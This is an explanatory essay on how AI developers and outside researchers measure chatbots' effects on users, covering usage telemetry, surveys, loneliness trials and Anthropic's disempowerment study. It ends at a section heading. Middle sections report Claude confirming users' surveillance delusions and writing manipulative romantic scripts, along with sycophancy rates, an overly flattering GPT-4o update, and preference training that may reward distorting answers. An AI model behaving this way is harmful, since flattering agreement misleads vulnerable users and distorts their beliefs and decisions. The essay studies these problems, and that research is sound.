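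OpenAI sets ε at 2, so one message can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. To decide how much noise this requires, OpenAI calculates how far one message could alter the tables. A message can affect one cell in each of up to 21 tables, by at most 1.5 each, so the maximum combined change is √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87. The guarantee covers messages rather than people, so someone who sends hundreds of messages has weaker protection than someone who sends one.

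Sampling limits the figures more than the noise does. If a category makes up half of all messages, its standard error is about 0.16 percentage points in a sample of 100,000, but about 2.2 points in a group of 500, which might be all the sampled messages from a small American state. A month's sample will usually contain no examples of something that happens in one message in a million.

OpenAI also combines detailed topics into broader categories before publishing them. "Self-expression" includes messages about relationships and personal reflection, along with greetings and role-playing games. "Practical guidance" includes both health questions and tutoring. Readers can learn little from these categories about whether people confide in ChatGPT instead of their friends.

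The latest edition, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), appeared on 26 October and covers use up to September 2026. It breaks messages down by topic, purpose, age, country and type of first name, and it shows that technical help and writing are more common in messages about work than in others. It covers only personal accounts and excludes Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so OpenAI says it probably understates business and technical use. The company publishes separate figures on organisations. The data also exclude children, because of the age limit, although they are among the people whose habits a new technology might change most.

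OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported in June that people were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. More than half of active users mainly used a language other than English. In May, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) listed the countries that had climbed fastest in the rankings for messages per person, including the Dominican Republic, which rose from 53rd to 44th, and Japan, which rose from 43rd to 35th. This growth is evidence that people find ChatGPT worth returning to. OpenAI also presents it as evidence that AI is benefiting much of humanity, but message counts don't show whether people are getting more done or asking for help with things they used to manage alone.

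*Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lets anyone copy and adapt the Signals tables, but outsiders still cannot use the underlying messages to answer new questions. Anthropic has partly allowed this kind of research. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies for Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups, listed in the post's appendix, were METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and laboratories at Stanford and Oxford. Anthropic's staff ran the data collection, and the groups analysed the aggregated results.

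### Asking the users

Anthropic regularly reports on Claude's use in its Economic Index. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced its week-long samples with a continuous one, which let it follow use hour by hour. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and people were most likely to ask for advice about sleep at around 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

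These figures show that Claude is part of many people's daily routines. They don't show what those people did before, or whether someone awake at 5 a.m. sleeps better after asking Claude. Anthropic recognised that it had lacked information about Claude's impact outside the conversation, and in April 2026 it began surveying people directly.

Anthropic used its privacy-preserving tools to link the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions. About 10% thought they were likely to lose their jobs within a year, and they worried more about junior colleagues than about themselves. When asked how AI had affected them so far, 68% said they were learning more and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. People who handed whole tasks to Claude were as likely as others to say they were learning more. Anthropic points out that these are self-assessments and that people's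 skills could be deteriorating without their noticing.

These questions are much closer to what Winner wanted people to ask, because they concern pay, security, meaning and contact with other people at work. But the sample differs greatly from the general public. Nearly 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also excluded people with fewer than five sessions, and it could not reach anyone who had never used Claude, such as a translator whose clients had switched to it.

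Interviews make it easier for people to raise something the company has not thought of. In December 2025, Anthropic used software called Anthropic Interviewer to interview 81,000 Claude users. Many reported large gains in productivity, and many worried about losing their work, especially those early in their careers. Anthropic tells participants that it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude, and that it may share them with outside researchers or journalists, subject to the choices they make during the session.

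Both companies published studies of scientists in early November 2026. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The researchers could see from the logs which tasks people brought to the model, but they needed a survey to learn that scientists considered finding ideas and gathering data more important to their results than data analysis.

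A day later, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, reported on more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists looking for a direction often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, though they usually supplied the idea themselves once they were developing a specific question. ChatGPT's suggestions could matter a great deal to science if many people are taking suggestions from the same few models. To find out whether they do matter, someone would have to compare what scientists go on to study with what they would otherwise have chosen, which their messages do not record.

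Other developers also collect a lot of data from their users. Tamkin and colleagues mention a study that sorted 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot into 25 categories. Google told Gemini users in its 2025 privacy notice that human reviewers, including contractors, read some of their conversations. In October of that year, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which posts and advertisements to show them. The social network X had already switched on a default setting in 2024 that let xAI train its Grok models on users' posts and conversations with Grok. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in its 2025 privacy policy that it collected users' prompts, uploaded files and typing rhythms. A privacy notice is weak evidence of what a company studies, since it mostly lists what the company may collect. Meta's announcement shows that a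 company can analyse conversations closely to sell advertising without studying how those conversations affect users.

### Where developers lose sight

Developers see the most when people use the developer's own app, but a model often reaches people through several companies. For example, a hospital might buy software for writing medical notes. The software company rents a model from a cloud provider, which has an agreement with the model's developer. A doctor then uses the software to write notes about a patient who hasn't been told about the model.

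A developer may be unable to see even the requests that businesses send to its model. Businesses usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets their software send it requests automatically. Anthropic's Economic Index covers only API traffic that comes directly to Anthropic, which excludes requests made through another company's cloud. Amazon has told customers of Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, that the models' developers cannot see customers' prompts or the answers.

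Contracts further limit what developers see. Tamkin and colleagues left all business customers out of their published results. Anthropic runs Clio on some of its direct API traffic for safety investigations, but it exempts certain trusted organisations that have zero-retention agreements. Under such an agreement the developer does not keep the conversations, so staff cannot search past ones for a problem they have just heard of. Businesses have good reasons to want this. A hospital, for example, may have a legal duty to protect its records. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, receive no data from copies that run on other people's machines.

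The software company can see what the doctor asked for and perhaps which sentences the doctor deleted, but it may know little about the model. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that this difficulty is general. They are current or former staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which held three workshops in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They also reviewed 87 papers. According to one, developers do not know how customers are using their models unless a deployer monitors or hears about the use and tells them. According to another, activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent.

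Even a deployer willing to report a problem may not know whom to tell. Workshop participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, or what to do after detecting something odd. Some employers do not know which AI systems their staff use, because employees turn to personal accounts for certain questions. The developer then has a record of the conversation and may correctly classify it as work, but the employer, who could see what happened to the work afterwards, does not know that AI was involved.

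The patient is the hardest person for developers to hear from. If the model leaves an allergy out of the notes and the patient falls ill, someone first has to suspect the notes. The report then has to pass from the patient through the doctor, the hospital, the software company and perhaps the cloud provider to reach the people who trained the model, and each organisation has to think it worth passing on. The tomato pickers, who did not use the harvester either, were in a similar position.

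As AI systems become more independent, developers could see less of how people use them, even inside their own products. Anthropic found that the user and Claude go back and forth 13 times in the median chat session that produces a blog post or article, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. The log of a single-prompt session shows a lot about what Claude did but very little about how the person reacted.

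### Developers as users

Developers also learn from their own staff, who use the models all day and can complain to the people who built them. These employees both make and use the technology, as did the farmers who rebuilt their cars, so they offer a test of whether its effects are easier to see when the same people do both.

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, the company's economists Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) describe how thoroughly it has reorganised its work around AI. By August, AI agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour that an employee worked. The company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson. Junior technical positions made up a smaller share of its hiring, and managers increasingly wanted judgment and independence and placed less weight on technical expertise. Human attention had become the bottleneck.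 Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff had begun building tools to keep track of the agents.

These are effects in Winner's sense, since they concern what "work" means at the company and who gets to do it. Wilmers and colleagues could find them because an employer knows far more about its staff than a developer knows about its customers. They could compare the same employee's output before and after a new tool, although early adopters may differ from those who wait. For most customers, Anthropic has their conversations but no record of what they sold, whom they hired or whether they kept their jobs.

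The study is evidence that makers sometimes ask about the effects of their technology, and it suggests that being close to the technology helps them investigate. But a company's staff don't represent the public well. They chose to work at an AI company, and their colleagues can repair the model when it fails them, so they may find the technology easier to live with than a clerk whose employer has just installed it.

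## What do usage records and ratings fail to show?

For nearly every Claude user outside its staff, Anthropic has transcripts of their chats, sometimes with ratings. But most of a chatbot's effects on people, institutions and habits happen away from the chat. Storing more transcripts would show little more of those effects, because each transcript ends when the chat does.

### What a transcript leaves out

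Most obviously, usage records and ratings don't show what people do afterwards. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots talked to Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. A sizable minority reflected on their behaviour during the chat, and some expressed a willingness to change. But the researchers found no difference between the participants' later behaviour and that of a control group, so anyone who read only the transcripts would have mistakenly called the experiment a success. Whether a person's conversation was reflective or hostile also did not predict how their behaviour changed.

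Transcripts also lack a comparison. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) defines the effect of having one conversation rather than another as

τ = E[Yᵢ(c) − Yᵢ(c′)],

where Yᵢ(c) is the outcome for person i after conversation c, such as a later attitude, and Yᵢ(c′) is the outcome for the same person after a different conversation. E means the average over everyone. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, which is why researchers assign people to groups at random. A developer's log contains c, but usually neither of the outcomes. And for many questions about chatbots the relevant alternative is not another chat at all. It might be a call to a sister, or a night's sleep.

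Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, or about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do about something in their own lives, most often their health or career. In 22% of cases the person mentioned having sought support elsewhere, for example from family or a professional. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed anybody's mind, or whom these people would otherwise have asked. Claude may have taken a friend's place or advised someone who would otherwise have asked nobody, and the transcript could be identical in either case.

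Usage records and ratings contain nothing directly from people who are affected by a product without using it, such as a user's friend. If a woman leaves her husband after consulting a chatbot, he appears in the log only as she described him.

Slow change is hard to see for a different reason. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, reviewed 28 cases of AI in use, in fields such as education and healthcare, and found that evaluators often mistook performance with AI's help for lasting ability. They define the usefulness of a system as

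U = C(after) − C(before),

where C is a list of measurable abilities that a particular person needs for a particular goal. "Before" can mean the person's ability before they started using the system, or their ability now without it. To find out whether someone has gained or lost a lasting skill, a researcher has to watch them work unaided, and at those moments the developer has no log. A student who writes an essay with ChatGPT every week for a year leaves a long record of successful conversations. The record would look the same if the student could no longer write an essay alone. Students also improve or decline for other reasons over a year, so even this subtraction needs a comparison group.

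*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns against treating heavy use of a chatbot as a sign of its effects on people. A chatbot may repeatedly endorse a user's plans, and the user may ask it for advice more often and become less satisfied with their friends. A log can show the endorsements and the requests, but somebody has to ask the user whether they have become less satisfied with their friends. Even if heavy users turn out to be lonelier, the loneliness may have come before the heavy use.

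Someone also has to decide what to count. OpenAI sorts messages into categories it chose beforehand, so a change that cuts across them may not show up. Clio does not need a fixed list of topics, which makes it easier to notice something unexpected, but an analyst still has to choose which feature of the conversations to summarise.

### Measuring the potential for disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most determined attempt so far to infer effects on users from transcripts. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and their two co-authors worked elsewhere. The four researchers asked whether Claude was leaving people less able to run their own lives. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

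They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might pressure them into putting economic needs above conservation, even though they care more about conservation. Or the person might understand the situation and know what they want. But because they are short of time, they might submit a public comment written by the chatbot that does not express their position.

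A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, and privacy restrictions limited the researchers to one conversation at a time. They therefore measured mainly what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health. That always creates some potential for disempowerment, but whether a patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interests.

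The sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer app between 12 and 19 December 2025. The analysis had four stages. First, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that were plainly just tool use, such as fixing code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each conversation's potential for the three kinds of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also graded four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence, and vulnerability. If the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, Opus checked for signs that it had happened. In the third stage, Opus summarised how Claude and the user had behaved. In the fourth, a program grouped similar summaries, as Clio does, and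 a model described each group.

Opus rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential for reality distortion, meaning that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or made up information and the user had rarely objected. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts this at about one conversation in 1,300, compared with one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at one in 50 to one in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic.

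Claude distorted beliefs more often by agreeing with users than by inventing things. In one group of conversations, people took technical glitches and coincidences as proof that they were under surveillance, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it wrote romantic messages for people to send, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them. Anthropic points out that the users took an active part by asking for verdicts and scripts, which they usually accepted with little resistance.

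The reliability of the rates depends on how well Opus graded the conversations. A person graded 50 of them on all seven scales, producing 350 labels to compare with the model's. Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts a mild case graded as moderate as a success. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening stage removed nearly 12% of those that Opus graded moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion.

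Because severe cases are rare, false alarms could matter more than missed cases. The 0.076% represents about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly graded as severe 0.5% of the 110,233 conversations that passed the screen, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations is far too small to detect an error rate that low. The summaries did expose one kind of mistake, in which Opus graded some users as submitting to Claude's authority when they had made Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture, not a precise estimate.

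Their definitions also leave out much of what Winner wanted people to examine. They write that neither a change in behaviour nor the loss of a skill is disempowering in itself, as when people who have GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. This is reasonable in a study of personal autonomy. But if most people came to have a chatbot write their love letters and were happy with the results, courtship would have become a different activity, even if nobody's beliefs or values were distorted. The screening stage also removed ordinary programming help, so the study could not have detected a change in what it means to be a programmer.

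Before settling on their categories, Sharma and colleagues had a model summarise whatever seemed relevant to empowerment in a set of conversations, and then grouped the summaries. But they chose the four amplifying factors partly because a single transcript was enough to identify them, which favours problems that show up quickly.

### From potential harm to actual harm

Opus could identify signs of actual harm only from what the user said in the same conversation. It counted reality distortion if the user had adopted a false belief or acted on one, and action distortion if the user had done something because of Claude and regretted it. Users who regretted a decision without connecting it to Claude did not count.

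Opus found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. It found no cases of actual value judgment distortion. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and roughly one in ten of them contained signs that it had happened. Because Opus checked both moderate and severe cases, comparing the 0.048% with the 0.076% of conversations that had severe potential doesn't show how often severe cases ended in harm.

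Some of these users had filed documents, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed. Others had sent an ex-partner or a relative a message Claude had drafted, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher. A person who regrets sending a message has little reason to return to the conversation that produced it. They might complain to a friend or start a new conversation, which the researchers could not connect to the old one. People who have adopted a false belief usually do not know it is false. The restriction to single conversations was more a privacy choice than a technical limit, since Anthropic's April 2026 survey linked people's answers to samples of their sessions.

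Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, about 76,000 of these would have severe potential for reality distortion, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. They consider 100 million conservative, because ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. The rates are more doubtful, since they come from one week of one company's consumer traffic. Claude's users do a lot of programming, so a chatbot used more for personal matters could have a higher rate. The rate could also be lower for a model that disagrees with users more often. These are numbers of conversations rather than people, and one troubled person could account for dozens.

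The same calculation gives 18,000 conversations a day in which users regret an action and blame the chatbot. If only a fraction r of the people who feel this way go back to the same conversation and say so, the true number is 18,000/r. With r at 10%, which is purely an assumption, that would be 180,000 conversations a day.

If r is 2%, the number rises to 900,000. That is about as many conversations as had moderate or severe potential for action distortion, since Opus classified 13,172 of the 1.5 million that way. So r cannot be much lower than 2% unless people also regret advice from conversations that Opus classified as harmless. False alarms would reduce all these numbers. If half of the 18,000 were false alarms, the estimate of 180,000 would fall to 90,000.

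Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to study a longer period the researchers used conversations that users had rated, which it keeps for longer. They had 563,612 of these, from October 2024 to November 2025. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the period, especially after May 2025. Personal subjects made up a growing share of the rated conversations, but the rate also rose within those subjects.

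Sharma and colleagues could not explain the rise. It was too gradual to be due only to the new models Anthropic released in May. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude improved, fewer people may have had basic failures to report, leaving troubled conversations as a larger share of the ratings. The only year-long record therefore cannot distinguish a change in Claude's users from a change in who clicks the rating buttons.

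### What a thumbs-up measures

Ratings add the judgment of the person affected. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the conversations they rated, but the share was higher where Opus had found moderate or severe potential for distortion, for all three kinds of distortion.

When users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, approval fell well below the baseline. This is only partly reassuring, because low ratings were to be expected in conversations that Opus had selected for containing regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations higher than average.

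None of this proves that people prefer distorting answers. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They also found that the share of conversations with distortion potential was higher in months when mental health was a more popular subject, with a correlation of 0.92, but this adds little because both figures rose over the period, and any two rising series will correlate. Still, the ratings were not lower, as they should have been if people had noticed the distortion and disliked it.

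People usually rate an answer before they know how it turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people took advice from either a helpful or an unhelpful assistant. Those who learned whether their answers were right judged the helpful assistant to be more reliable and less often mistaken. Without that feedback, the two assistants got similar ratings for reliability. Someone who asks a chatbot whether their partner is manipulative will seldom get such feedback, and won't have it when asked to rate the answer.

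Ratings can also describe a conversation accurately but miss its consequences. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters over three weeks with different versions of a chatbot. One version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with users whether or not agreement was warranted. People found its conversations more helpful than those of a neutral version, yet they became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Ratings of the chatbot would not have revealed this difference.

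Flawed ratings matter more if developers train chatbots on them. Many developers use a preference model, a program that learns from people's choices between answers to predict which one they would prefer. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the preference model scores highly. If people like distorting answers, the chatbot could learn to give more of them.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model of the kind used to train Claude would reward such answers. They had Opus write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a distorting answer, such as a dubious claim for the chatbot to confirm. Haiku, instructed to be as validating and directive as possible, answered each ten times, and the researchers kept the 360 conversations most likely to produce a distorting answer. They then collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without those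 instructions, and had the preference model choose the best from groups of different sizes.

Varying N, the number of answers in the group, shows whether the preference model favours distorting ones. Suppose that 30% of answers are distorting. If the model's ranking is unrelated to distortion, it will pick a distorting answer 30% of the time, whatever N is. If it always ranks distorting answers last, it will pick one only when all N answers are distorting, which has a probability of 0.3^N, or less than 1% when N is 4. If it always ranks them first, it will pick one whenever the group contains any, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7^N, or 76% when N is 4.

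When the real preference model chose from more answers, the share of distorting ones neither rose nor fell greatly, much as with the model that gave no weight to distortion. This is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, perhaps because Anthropic had trained the preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But it also means this part of training did little to remove distorting answers. The test has weaknesses, since the conversations were artificial and Opus sometimes graded answers differently for no apparent reason.

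Developers also use approval to decide which version of a chatbot to release, and here an average can hide people for whom the change is very bad. Mondal and Bhardwaj call this distributional concealment. Take a hypothetical A/B test of a new version that raises approval by 1 point out of 100 for 99.9% of users and lowers it by 50 points for the other 0.1%. The average change is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−50) ≈ 0.95,

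so the test reports an improvement. If a million people tried the new version, 1,000 of them would be much less happy with it. Breaking the results down by topic might not reveal them either. Even if all 1,000 were among 50,000 users who mainly asked about relationships, average approval in that group would fall by just 0.02 points.

The example makes ratings look more reliable than they are, because it assumes that people who fare badly give the chatbot low ratings. Claude's users with false beliefs rated it favorably, so a test based on approval would have counted them as a success. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it released an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model after A/B tests in which users seemed to like it.

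### The gaps that practitioners name

People who monitor AI systems for a living recognise many of these problems. At the US government workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants named the streetlight effect, which is the tendency to search where data are easy to find, and Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people are under pressure to improve it. Thumbs-up ratings are vulnerable to both because they are easy to collect and a developer can train a model to earn more of them.

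Rao and colleagues sorted the comments into six kinds of monitoring. Human factors, which covers how people and AI systems interact, had the longest list of problems. It also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, which they think may mean that researchers have neglected it. Participants wanted to know how to detect users changing their behaviour because of a system. They also wanted to know who the users were, since a mistake matters more if the user is a child or a doctor, but finding out can mean collecting information that identifies people.

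One participant expected people to answer pop-up surveys only if they were unhappy. Four fifths of Claude's ratings were positive, which does not fit that expectation, but people who rate conversations may still be unusual in other ways.

Another complaint was that companies underuse the telemetry they already have and should think harder about the patterns of use it shows. If so, some of what developers don't know is in their own records, but nobody has examined those records with the right question in mind. American planners in 1966 were in much the same position with their counts of bombed bridges in North Vietnam.

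The participants found large-scale impacts harder to define, let alone measure, and asked how to tell whether some groups were suffering more than others. Reports of individual incidents are a poor way to find out. One paper in the review asks how they could capture a harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them. The effects Winner describes are often like this. For example, a family that stopped going to its village church after buying a car had no incident to report.

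These comments reflect the opinions of people who accepted an invitation, and the number of comments about a problem does not show how serious it is. Rao and colleagues also kept the subject manageable by counting only measurements of an AI system and the components that interact directly with it, leaving out social indicators and broad economic trends. Even their category for large-scale impacts consists of measuring "system properties that have wide downstream impacts", so the effects on people would have to be studied separately.

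### Where telemetry works better than asking

Transcripts are much better than surveys or experiments, though, at finding rare events. The five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues produced 12,766 conversations between people and AI, which is a lot for an experiment. At the rate found in Claude's traffic, about ten of these would have had severe potential for reality distortion, compared with about 1,140 in the December sample. Surveys also rely on people knowing what happened to them. Someone who believes that Claude has confirmed a plot against them will not report that it misled them.

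Telemetry also lets a company compare behaviour before and after an exact date. In the pilot that gave outside researchers access to its analysis tool, Anthropic took about 250,000 Claude Code conversations for METR from a period that included the release of a new model, so that METR could compare use before and after the release. A survey that began after the release would have had to rely on people's memories. But users and their tasks change from month to month, so a difference between the two periods is not necessarily due to the new model.

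Transcripts are most useful for finding faults in what the model says, because they record its exact words. In the study of personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations when people pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't. People pushed back most often when the subject was a relationship, and Claude usually had only one side of the story.

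Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations that imitated the ways people push back, and used them to train its next models. To test those models, it took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. The new models continued these conversations as if they had written the earlier replies. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cannot tell how much of the drop came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models. The test also graded only Claude's answers, so it cannot show whether people who ask Claude about their relationships now make better decisions.

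## Who discovered the effects known so far?

Usage records and ratings miss most of what happens after a chat, but trials, surveys, payroll data and interviews with families have revealed some of it. We can say roughly who first reported each of six effects. A developer was first to report only one, emotional reliance, and even that had precedents. The encyclopedia's claim that little research goes into effects is therefore doubtful for AI, though much of the research came from people who had not built the systems. Most of the delays given here are counted from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

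### Emotional reliance

OpenAI saw early signs of emotional reliance in its own testing. Its *GPT-4o System Card*, an August 2024 safety report on a model that could hold spoken conversations, described testers who talked to the model as if they shared a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI warned that people might come to need less human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It also considered whether a model that people can interrupt at any time might change their manners with each other. Winner wanted people to ask such questions in advance, and OpenAI asked them before most of its customers had the voice feature.

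Researchers knew about attachment to chatbots long before OpenAI studied it. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Other researchers had described users who depended on the companion app Replika. But OpenAI said it would study attachment further, and in early 2025 it published two studies with the MIT Media Lab.

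In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness or affection. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature for three months, and 4,076 people answered a pop-up survey. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional language, and only a minority of even the heavy users thought of ChatGPT as a friend. Anthropic could hardly have found such a group in its 2025 study of emotional conversations, because it drew about 4.5 million conversations at random and the emotional ones averaged no more than 1.15 per person.

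The other study was a randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics, which made nine groups. They then fitted a model of roughly this form for each outcome, such as loneliness:

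L(end) = a + b·L(start) + c·(text or voice) + d·(topic) + e·(daily minutes) + controls.

Voice users ended slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but these advantages faded among people who used it for longer each day. People who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

Result e attracted the most attention. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial, and they saw less of other people, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. Random assignment supports a causal reading of c and d, but not of e, because participants chose their own daily minutes. Someone having a bad month might both talk to ChatGPT more and become lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that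 the small overall fall in loneliness could have been due to holidays or the time of year.

### Taking the chatbot away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, published in November 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues supplied the missing comparison by asking regular users to stop. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including any sent from a phone.

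The researchers measured the effect as the difference between two changes,

(T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

where T and C are the average scores of the two-week and one-day groups, before (0) and during (1) the experiment. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. These participants also met more people in person and felt better supported, and they spent about as much time working as the others. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16.

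Few participants had been using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants wrote that during the two weeks they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. A recipe from ChatGPT may be just as good as an aunt's, but asking her also involves a conversation. Of all the AI studies described here, this one is closest to Winner's example of the driver who could not stop to invite his friend to dinner.

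The evidence is still fragile. Zhao and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found, and their result is compatible with a true effect close to zero. Participants knew what they had given up and reported their own loneliness. They were also willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably excludes the people who rely on it most. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. General well-being did not change, and 42% of the two-week group's written answers described little or no change in their social lives.

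The two trials also differ on heavy use. In the earlier one, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end. In the new one, daily use made no difference to how much people benefited from stopping, but those who had held an account for longer benefited more. Perhaps habits take years to form, in which case a four-week trial would miss them. Short studies of companion apps are more favourable. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, an app maker's review of the research, Moen (2026) reports that a session with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and contrasts this with a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults, in which heavier use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted heavier use.

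Researchers outside OpenAI ran the new trial in the summer of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. They did not need access to the company's records because participants could share their own.

### What surveys add

Surveys can reach people whom a developer's logs leave out. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) reports on a survey by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. It covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Some were too young to appear in OpenAI's published usage figures, and nearly half of the respondents in the United States, Britain and Canada had used AI no more than a few times in the past month.

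A third of the young people had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained both. One possible explanation for both is the lack of a trusted adult outside the family, which stood out among young people who had none of the kinds of friendship studied.

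Such a link can arise even if AI has no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 20% of young people are very lonely and that half of them use an AI companion because they are lonely. If a third of all young people use one, then about 29% of those who are not very lonely must use one too. About 30% of companion users would then be very lonely, twice the 15% rate among non-users.

Surveys also record worries that would never appear in a rating. For *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed American adults in May 2026. Among those who used chatbots, 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on them for answers and 22% had felt manipulated. Many also said that chatbots had helped them learn. These are opinions, and trials with students and programmers have shown that people can misjudge how a tool affects them.

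### Delusional beliefs

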